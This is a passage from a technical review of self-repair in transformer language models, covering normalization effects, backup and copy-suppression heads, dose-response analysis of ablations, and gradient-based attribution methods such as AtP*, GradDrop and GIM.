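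Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give separate evidence of how much normalization matters. For each head in GPT-2 small, they compared the direct effect when the scale is frozen and when it is recomputed. The average gap was 49% of the average effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of the scale, and the gap fell to zero. These models predict text almost as well as the originals. Any self-repair in them would have to come from heads or MLPs, so the models would be useful for measuring how those components respond, separately from normalization.

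### Does normalization count as compensation?

The answer depends partly on the outcome measure. Normalization multiplies all the centred logits by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 14 in the previous example and the head does not write to it.

| | Right token | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Head ablated, scale frozen | 14.5 | 14 | 0.5 |
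| Head ablated, scale free | 14.79 | 14.28 | 0.51 |

Normalization restores 0.29 of the correct token's logit but only 0.01 of the logit difference. If the competing token's logit were 5, it would restore 0.19 of the difference. Two studies of the same ablation can therefore report different amounts of self-repair if one measures a single logit and the other measures a logit difference.

A good argument for counting the scale as a mediator is that freezing it would hide most of what "entropy neurons" do. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes these neurons in the last MLP, which barely write to the logits directly and act mainly by changing the scale. For six such neurons, ablation affected the model's loss much more when the scale was free to change than when it was frozen. For 100 random neurons, the difference was not significant. Baroni and colleagues found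 that ablating three entropy neurons no longer affected the loss in the version of GPT-2 medium without normalization.

When a head is ablated, the change in normalization scale amplifies whatever is left, including support for wrong answers, but does not restore the information the head supplied. This rescaling is therefore part of the ablation's total effect, but it is not evidence that another component can perform the head's function. Reporting it separately from the responses of later heads and MLPs avoids confusing the two.

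### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the self-repair is 0.7. They call this "anti-erasure". Anti-erasure requires the neuron to respond to the head. If an earlier component drove both, removing the head would leave the subtraction in place.

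They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and selected the tokens where the final MLP repaired the most. On each token, the neuron that repaired the most had usually lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP as a whole had usually raised the score, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have missed that the neuron was lowering it.

A few neurons often account for much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they selected. The neurons differed between prompts: after head 10.11 was ablated in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

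Picking the strongest repairers on each token makes their role look larger than it is. About 40% of the final layer's neurons also changed, by small amounts that mostly cancelled, so the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. (*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats apparent repair as the release of opposition already present in the intact model, the subject of the next section.)

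### Repair at different model sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Using the IOI task, they zero-ablated heads that retrieve the right name until the lost direct contribution was about 0.8 logits in each model. They then measured how much the logit difference fell on 2,000 new prompts.

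To test which heads were responsible, they repeated the ablation while freezing other heads at their clean outputs. First they froze the backup heads, chosen because they had supplied 90% of the positive attention response on a separate set of prompts. Then they also froze two "suppressor" heads, which typically lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. All other later components could still respond.

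| Model | Direct contribution lost | Actual loss | Share offset | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 0.878 | 1.018 |

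A negative loss means that the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation. The three smallest models overcorrected on average, while the three largest kept more than half of the loss. (In the 1.4B model, freezing the other heads also reduced the direct contribution lost, to 0.707.)

In the three smallest models here, a search for circuits based on total effects would find no loss from removing these heads. Rushing and Nanda's argument that incomplete repair need not ruin such a search therefore fails for these models. They had argued that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when later components hide part of their effect.

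Freezing components also exposes breakage that repair had hidden. In the 2.8B model, ordinary ablation caused a loss of only 0.476, but freezing both groups raised it to 1.770. That is twice the direct contribution of the ablated heads, so the remaining components must have made the damage worse. In the 12B model, the net change in attention heads restored 0.07 logits, but freezing the backups raised the loss by 0.30. Some heads can therefore protect the answer considerably even when the net response is small.

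In the 1B model, a single backup head supplied nearly all of the positive attention response, and the net attention response was 1.106. Freezing that head raised the loss by only 0.101, but freezing the suppressors as well raised it by a further 0.940. The suppressors could evidently compensate when the backup head was frozen, so how much compensation is attributed to each depends on which one the experimenter freezes first, as it did in the capped toy network.

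Normalization offset 6% of the lost contribution in the 12B model and 15% in the 410M model. We would expect these shares to be lower than 30% because Gupta and colleagues used a logit difference. But the task and the ablation method also differed, so their experiments do not isolate this cause.

Repair also declined with model size when the researchers damaged heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantization. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.91 in the largest. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. Quantized heads still work, but less accurately, so self-repair can occur even when a component's output is not completely replaced. But when the researchers pruned heads at random, repair showed no steady trend with size.

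These results come from one narrow task and one trained model of each size. They do not conflict with the 70% recovery in Chinchilla, which was measured on factual prompts by ablating whole layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when a layer was deleted or adjacent layers were swapped, and that models with more layers were more robust. Greater robustness is also compatible with weaker repair, because each layer in a deeper model may contribute less to the output, so that removing one lowers accuracy only slightly even if nothing compensates.

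### Why self-repair arises

Ordinary use never involves ablation, so the ability to recover from it seems a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout causes backup heads, but Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which shows that self-repair can arise without it. Dropout could still strengthen the effect in models that use it, such as GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues instead propose a "natural dropout" conjecture. If training updates occasionally break a component, networks that can work without it have an advantage during training, though not afterwards. No experiment has yet tested this conjecture.

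Self-repair could also be a side effect of the intervention. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, then found that normalization caused part of the effect. They warn that an ablation can put a network into a state that no input produces, and that other cases of repair may have similarly uninteresting causes. But a general reaction to disturbance does not explain every case. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with random changes of the same size. Compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the change.

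Rushing and Nanda favor the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation of self-repair, though they call it speculative. It holds that many layers each improve a running guess at the next token, and that several heads in different layers can make the same improvement. Normally the earliest of these heads makes it, which leaves the later ones nothing to correct. If an ablation removes the earliest head, the error remains in the residual stream and a later head corrects it.

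Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits this explanation well. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. On the IOI task, they start copying names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also added heads' outputs back into those heads' own inputs. The more they added, the less head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed, as if it stopped contributing once its task was complete. But other heads contributed more in the same test.

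The hypothesis does not fit every component. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads also carry out a specific step that later heads depend on, and this looks more like a fixed circuit than a series of improved guesses.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues counts against the simplest explanation, that a backup head contributes little because it reads the earlier head's output directly. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads but left it in place for every other component. The backup heads did not contribute more after this partial removal, but they did after a full ablation. Their response must therefore depend on changes elsewhere in the network, which could include a signal passed on by other components.

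*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as support for the iterative inference hypothesis. This support is weak because researchers proposed the hypothesis partly to explain self-repair. Evidence from intact models would be more independent.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and visible by 21%, so the model learned it.

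In a further experiment, doubling how much of one layer's output reached the next made the next layer write more strongly in the opposite direction. Removing that output could make the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output, which resembles self-repair.

They also approximated each layer's response to small changes as linear. Many of the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly had a response near −1. Under this approximation, a response of −1 means that the next layer fully cancels a small addition and fully makes up for a small removal. Other directions had a response near 0.5, so removing a small amount would reduce the total by about 1.5 times that amount. Adjacent layers could therefore produce both repair and breakage through their ordinary operation.

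This mechanism cannot be the general cause of self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, which has both backup heads and repair by single neurons.

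## Components that already oppose the one removed

When a later component makes up for a loss, it may have switched on in response. It may also have been working against the lost component all along, and its opposition may have faded once there was nothing left to oppose. Ablation can't easily separate these two explanations, as two versions of the toy network's backup show. One version, B = max(0, 3x − P), outputs nothing while P works normally. The other, B = 3x − P, always responds to P. On the clean prompt, their outputs change as follows when we lower P step by step:

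| P | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Standing opponent | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two versions differ only when P is above 3, close to its ordinary value. Deleting P gives an output of 3 in both.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. The head's main role is to lower the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. It does this by attending back to the earlier appearance. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering that token's logit raises the probability of the right answer, "war".

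Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except copy suppression, then ran the model on ordinary web text. The remaining copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

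This explains why the head lowers the right answer in the IOI task. "Mary" appears in the prompt and the name movers predict it, so the head suppresses it, though not enough to change the model's top prediction. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the suppression weakens. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the name movers' output to the negative heads with their output from a prompt with unrelated names. The negative heads had attended more to "Mary" than to the other name, but after the replacement they attended about equally to both.

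To measure how much this contributes to self-repair, they compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y) ablating the name movers. A head's share of the repair is

(y − x) / Σ(y − x),

where the sum runs over all later components. The two negative heads together account for 39%.

The name movers' output makes negative heads attend more to the predicted name and backup heads attend less to it. Without the name movers, negative heads suppress "Mary" less and backup heads copy it more, and both changes raise the logit difference. The signal that controls the backup heads is still unclear. McDougall and colleagues edited the backup heads' input to remove the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary", and most backup heads hardly changed.

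### Changing a neuron by degrees

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that existed before the ablation. In its main experiments, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements are true or false. Each true statement has a false counterpart that differs only in the fact it asserts. The outcome is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

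The researchers first looked for a "core", the neurons that carry the verdict. They found one such neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Swapping the core's values between the two statements of a pair reduced the gap between the model's outputs by 53% to 57%, which the paper reports as the core's share of the total effect. This figure is the total indirect effect plus the pure indirect effect, divided by the total effect, so a core that carried the whole effect would reverse the gap and give 200%. The average of the two indirect effects is 26% to 28% of the total effect.

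The researchers then changed the core by degrees. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. They set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ,

where λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the neuron has its ordinary value, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. At λ = 0 it has the same value for both statements, so it gives no information about which one is true.

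At each dose, they measured the contributions of 81 later "directions". A direction is a neuron, one output channel of an attention head, or one axis of a weight matrix. The researchers had chosen these directions from the weights alone, because they raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsehood. The contribution of a direction r is

E(λ) = D(λ) − D(λ, r swapped),

where D is the outcome with the core at dose λ. In the second term, r takes the value it has on the partner statement, whose core receives the same dose. This amounts to noising r in a network with an altered core. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it.

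### A straight line for each direction

The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The term "own" is the direction's contribution from sources other than the core, because the core no longer distinguishes the two statements at λ = 0. The slope γ measures how much the direction's contribution depends on the core. In the intact model, the contribution is own + γ. The paper calls a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

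The strongest counterweight in Qwen is a neuron in the last layer, with an own term of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. On the line, its contribution is −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the neutral dose and −0.63 after a full swap. The measured values are −2.87 in the intact model and −0.51 after a full swap. Removing the core's signal therefore improves the outcome by about 1.2 logits through this neuron, but the neuron still opposes the right verdict. It starts to support the verdict only when the researchers push the core beyond its partner's value.

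The researchers fitted each line at λ = +1, 0 and −1, with separate own terms for true and false statements, then tested it at +½ and −½. The held-out R², the share of variance the lines explain at these new doses, was 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The paper describes all 68 as following the law, but the test checked only the slope, not whether the response was linear. For one of the Mistral neurons that passed, the line predicted responses at the new doses no better than a constant would. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on which directions the researchers chose to test.

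The weights partly predict the slopes. The researchers measured how closely the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which each direction reads the residual stream. Directions with stronger alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But alignment does not predict whether a direction opposes or reinforces the core. It also predicts the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it is evidence of a strong connection but not specifically of compensation.

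The same counterweights appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so the tuning did not create them. Many also responded to a different intervention, a learned perturbation applied throughout the network. Of 31 directions that were inactive or opposed the right verdict in the intact model, 15 supported it under the swap, under the perturbation and under both together.

### Ablations as uncontrolled doses

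Setting a core neuron to any value v is equivalent to giving it the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ.

The experimenter chooses v when ablating the neuron, but the dose also depends on the neuron's values on that pair of statements. Suppose a neuron has values of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and values of 4.5 and 3.5 on a second pair. The midpoint is 4 for both pairs. The table gives the dose on the true statement for several replacements, assuming that the neuron's average over the reference inputs is 5.

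| Replacement | Value | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Resample ablation, draw of 6 | 6 | +1 | +4 |
| Resample ablation, draw of 2 | 2 | −1 | −4 |

For the first pair, mean ablation removes only a quarter of the difference in the neuron's value between the two statements, while zero ablation moves the neuron well past its value on the other statement. A random draw can leave the neuron's value unchanged or replace it with the value from the other statement. The doses for the second pair are four times as large because its two values are closer together.

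Because of these differences, two studies of the same model could report very different amounts of self-repair without either being wrong. Under the law, moving the core from +1 to λ changes a later direction's contribution by γ(λ − 1). With the Qwen neuron's slope of γ = −1.16, mean ablation on the first pair would give compensation of 0.58, and a draw of 2 would give 2.32.

Averaging can also hide these differences. Δ has the opposite sign on the false statement, so a replacement that is a dose of −2 on the true statement is a dose of +2 on the false one. If every response were linear, the effects of the two doses would cancel in a balanced average. They need not cancel if a study uses only one kind of prompt or if the responses are curved.

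*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also measured the doses that mean ablation gives to two name movers in the IOI circuit. The median dose was close to zero for both, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. Uncontrolled doses may explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair, but the paper did not repeat their experiments.

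### Is self-repair only released opposition?

A good fit to a straight line does not rule out a component that switches on only past a threshold. For example, the toy backup B = max(0, 3 − P) outputs 0 until P falls below 3. If P = 4 is a dose of +1 and P = 0 a dose of −1, the backup's outputs at doses +1, 0 and −1 are 0, 1 and 3. A straight line fitted to these three values explains 96% of their variance and predicts the outputs at +½ and −½ with an R² of 0.83, within the range reported for the four models.

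The real responses are measurably curved too. At the held-out doses, the squared error of the straight lines was about six times that of quadratic curves fitted to the same three doses. The researchers point out that adding a quadratic term changes the slopes by only 0.6% to 2.5%. This small change is weak evidence that the responses are straight, because the doses are symmetric around zero and the slope is therefore almost independent of the curvature. For the toy backup, the best slope is −1.5 with or without the quadratic term. The researchers acknowledge that their test shows the response is smooth but is not evidence for a straight line over other smooth curves.

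Outside the range from −1 to +1, the law usually fails. Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines beyond a full swap. The others left theirs mostly because the responses levelled off. Zero and mean ablation can both give doses outside this range, so the law does not reliably predict their results. The researchers also say they cannot rule out components that have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after ablation. Their main evidence comes from a single true/false task and from directions selected for their vocabulary, so they could easily have missed such components.

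The IOI circuit is a more independent test because other researchers had already identified its heads. The test used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names in each prompt pair. Seven of the ten later heads examined met the criteria for the law, and all seven were counterweights. The next table compares the slopes of seven of the ten heads with measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who noised each head before and after ablating all three name movers.

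| Head | Group | Slope γ | Change in noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (not reliable) | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (not reliable) | +0.02 |

The same three heads respond most under both methods, which is good evidence that the slopes are related to compensation. Head 10.1 barely responds under either method. Head 10.10 has a small but reliable slope, yet removing the name movers hardly changes its effect. These two heads therefore show little compensation for either explanation to account for.

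The heads that do respond differ in how much of their change is reduced opposition. Head 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model and raised it by 0.27 after the ablation, so most of its change was reduced opposition. Head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24, which is 0.36 of reduced opposition and 0.24 of new support. Head 10.2 went from +0.05 to +0.31, and none of its change was reduced opposition because it already raised the logit difference slightly in the intact model.

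The case of head 10.2 shows that the paper's argument combines the claim that a compensator's response follows a fixed rule that also operates in the intact model with the claim that the compensator opposes the right answer there. A negative slope supports the first claim but does not establish the second. For instance, one Mistral direction has an own term of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083. It contributes 0.219 in the intact model and 0.385 after a full swap, so the paper classifies it as a counterweight even though it supports the right verdict throughout.

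The slope also depends on which other components are free to respond. The second negative name mover, head 11.10, was an exception to the law because its response was curved. When the researchers made head 10.7 part of the core, the response became almost straight and the slope nearly quadrupled. Copy suppression explains why the two heads interact. Once one head has lowered a token's score, the other has less to suppress, so it can compensate for changes in the first.

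Gong and colleagues interpret their results as backups being recruited. The eight backups together already supported the right answer in the intact model, so their overall gain was not released opposition, although some of them, such as head 11.2, did oppose the right answer. The other heads' combined direct contribution rose from −0.77 to +0.39. About two thirds of that rise only brought their contribution up to zero, which fits released opposition better than recruitment.

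The backups' response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, while random heads hardly changed. This gradual growth is consistent with a fixed response to the name movers, but also with switching if different heads switch on at different points. About 80% of the growth in the backups' ablation effect remained when the researchers froze normalization, so most of that growth does not come from rescaling.

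Conditional co-ablation cannot settle the question because it scores components by how much their ablation effects grow. A head whose opposition fades has a smaller effect after the name movers are removed. For head 10.7, the size of the noising effect falls from 1.25 to 0.27. The score favours newly important supporters and tends to miss heads like this. Gong and colleagues' proof uses a constructed example in which the backup is completely dormant, but the real backups already had some effect in the intact model.

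Self-repair in the IOI circuit therefore includes both reduced opposition and increased support. The evidence does not show whether the increased support comes from a fixed response or from heads that switch on. To find out, researchers would need to test many small doses near the name movers' ordinary values, where the two toy backups differ.

### What the removed component contributed

How we should count a component's contribution depends on whether its compensator was already active. In the earlier example of anti-erasure, a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The total effect of 0.3 accurately measures the head's net contribution in the intact model, because the neuron makes this subtraction on every ordinary run. The direct effect of 1 measures what the head wrote before the neuron cancelled most of it.

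Both figures are valid, but mixing them causes errors. We can assign 1 to the head and −0.7 to the neuron, which add up to 0.3. If we assign the head its total effect of 0.3 and still assign −0.7 to the neuron, we count the cancellation twice.

In the original toy network, by contrast, the backup switches on only after the ablation, so nothing cancels P's output on the clean prompt. The direct effect of 4 therefore describes P's contribution to the clean run, while the total effect of 1 describes how well the network can do without P.

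The name movers fall between these cases. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, they contributed 2.52 directly to the logit difference, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28, so the rest of the network made up for 2.24. If 39% of this came from weaker copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues found, then about 0.87 of the name movers' output was already being cancelled in the intact model, and their net contribution would be about 1.65. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different ablations, and it assumes that none of the other compensation came from weaker opposition. But it is far from both the direct effect of 2.52 and the total effect of 0.28, so neither is a good estimate of what the name movers added to the intact model's answer.

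## Gradient scores and attribution graphs with parts of the model frozen

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component on every prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient also reflects how later components respond, so compensation can distort the estimate, and the approximation adds other errors. Freezing parts of the model can remove some of these errors, but it also changes which effect the score estimates.

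### One backward pass for every component

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the same calculation that networks use in training, gives this rate for every activation in the model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, multiplies the rate by the change that a patch would make. If a component's output is h on the clean prompt and h' on the corrupted prompt, the estimates are

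denoising: (h − h') · ∂Y/∂h, with the gradient from the corrupted run

noising: (h' − h) · ∂Y/∂h, with the gradient from the clean run.

Scoring every component in one direction takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Both formulas assume that the output changes linearly with the component's activation, h. Suppose that Y = h + h², with h = 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output falls from 6 to 0 when we noise the component and rises from 0 to 6 when we denoise it. The gradient is 1 + 2h, which is 5 on the clean run and 1 on the corrupted run, so the estimates are −10 and +2. The two estimates differ in size even though nothing else in this network could interact with the component. A difference between noising and denoising is therefore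 evidence of an interaction only if the researcher runs the actual patches.

The toy network's backup causes a different error. On the clean prompt, B = max(0, 3 − P) is 0 and stays 0 when P falls slightly below 4. The gradient of Y with respect to P is therefore 1, and the noising estimate is −4, which happens to equal P's natural direct effect. The true change is −1, because B becomes positive once P falls below 3. If the backup instead always opposes P, with B = 3 − P, it cancels every change in P, so the gradient and the effect of the full patch are both 0.

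A gradient score includes opposition that is already active but doesn't include a backup that is still dormant. Comparing gradients with full patches could help separate these two explanations of self-repair, although other nonlinear steps in a real model would also make the two numbers differ.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream. He recommends it for generating hypotheses that researchers then check by other methods.

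### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for components that have a large effect when patched but a low gradient score, and found that many were queries and keys of attention heads. Softmax, the function that turns a head's attention scores into weights, is almost flat when one position has nearly all the weight. With two positions, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead in score. At d = 6, the weight is 0.998 and its gradient with respect to d is only 0.0025. If a patch changes d to −2, the linear estimate of the drop in weight is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, but the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12.

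Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the step exactly. They insert the patched query or key, recalculate the attention weights, and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. In the example, this gives the correct change of −0.88 in the weight, and only the rest of the network is approximated. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The result is still an estimate of the noising effect.

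Gradient scores can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose noising a component has a direct effect of −1.00 and later layers restore 0.90, so the total effect is −0.10. If the gradient overestimates the restored part by 10%, the estimated total is −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

To address this problem, Kramár and colleagues use a procedure they call GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, which amounts to holding the layer at its clean value. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one.

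Suppose the component in the example is in the first of five layers and the third layer does all the compensating. Blocking the third layer gives 1.00, blocking each of the other later layers gives 0.01, and blocking the component's own layer gives 0. The score is 1.03/4, or about 0.26, so the component no longer looks negligible. GradDrop averages the sizes of several path-specific effects, so its score differs from both the total effect of 0.10 and the direct effect of 1.00. The score is useful for ranking components rather than for measuring their effects.

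Kramár and colleagues tested the combined method, AtP*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects, including those used to confirm each candidate by patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that patched components in groups, and recomputing attention recovered many of the components it missed. GradDrop helped mainly on single prompt pairs, because cancellation depends on the particular prompts and averaging over many pairs reduces it.

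On one factual prompt, GradDrop's three most prominent corrections were to neurons that the plain method had ranked far too low. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues look for components that the scores still miss by patching random subsets of the low-ranked ones and comparing subsets with and without each component, as in the set scores described earlier. If components interact only in pairs, the difference is the component's own effect plus a fraction of its interactions with the others. They treat the interaction part as bias, although it is also the part that can reveal a backup.

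### Changing the gradient to estimate a joint effect

Attention can also compensate within a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head gives the first two positions a weight of 0.5 each, so its output is 1. If we remove the first position's attention score, the second takes all the weight and the output stays 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both scores.

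Let s be the attention weights, a the scores before the softmax, and g the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The gradient for position j is

∂Y/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k).

For the first position, the second position's term is zero because both have the same g, and the third position's term is zero because its weight is zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that it makes the gradient vanish. In the saturated example, a full patch has a large effect that the gradient does not capture. Here, patching a single score has no effect, so the gradient is correct, but neither the gradient nor the single patch measures the joint effect of the two positions.

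Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), runs the model as usual but changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It divides the attention scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax, which spreads the weight more evenly. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.3% to 3.9%, and the gradient for each of the others becomes several times larger.
- It treats the normalization scale as a constant, which removes the repair by normalization described earlier.
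- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. For example, if a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 180. Multiplying the gradient by x gives 360, because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve a model's performance. Across 11 combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching applied to connections. The best earlier gradient method with results on all 11, which averages gradients along a path between the two inputs, scored 1.56. A score above 1 means the circuits did better than the whole model, which can happen when they leave out components that oppose the answer. On a second measure, which rewards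 matching the model and ignores the sign of each component's score, GIM did only about as well as the averaging method.

The attention change seems to contribute less than the other two. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn on a related task, scoring the words of a prompt. For yes/no questions in Gemma-2-2B, the damage from deleting the top-ranked words was 0.59 with all three changes, 0.53 without the attention change, 0.37 without frozen normalization and 0.09 without the halving. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that attention self-repair was what limited earlier methods.

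Edin and colleagues tested this more directly by ablating the two largest attention scores in cases that met their criteria for self-repair. Ablating both at once did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, and the modified gradient was closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient was. GIM therefore estimates a different quantity from single-component patching, as they intended. They acknowledge that GIM assumes every intervention changes all the interacting scores at once, which will not always be true.

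### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the original target, the effect of patching one component, and estimate the error of the straight-line approximation. If δ is the change in the component's output and H the matrix of second derivatives, then

true effect = gradient estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder.

For Y = h + h², the second derivative is 2 and δ is −2, so the correction is ½ · 2 · 4 = 4, which changes the noising estimate from −10 to the correct −6. The interaction between a component and its bypass also depends on curvature, but it multiplies two different changes, while this term squares one change. The calculation needs only one more backward pass for each component, without building the full matrix H.

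The curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole path from a neuron to the output with that of the neuron's own activation function. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into smaller steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each step. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

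| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 89.5 |

The correction works very well on IOI in two of the models, but it leaves more than half of the original error on every factual task that Zhang and Wang tested. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is consistent with its benchmark results, because a method that estimates joint effects well should disagree with single patches wherever components compensate for one another.

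In GPT-2, previous-token head 4.11 of the IOI circuit ranked 7th by actual patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised it to 12th. A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. For head 4.11, the ratio of the correction to the estimate was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

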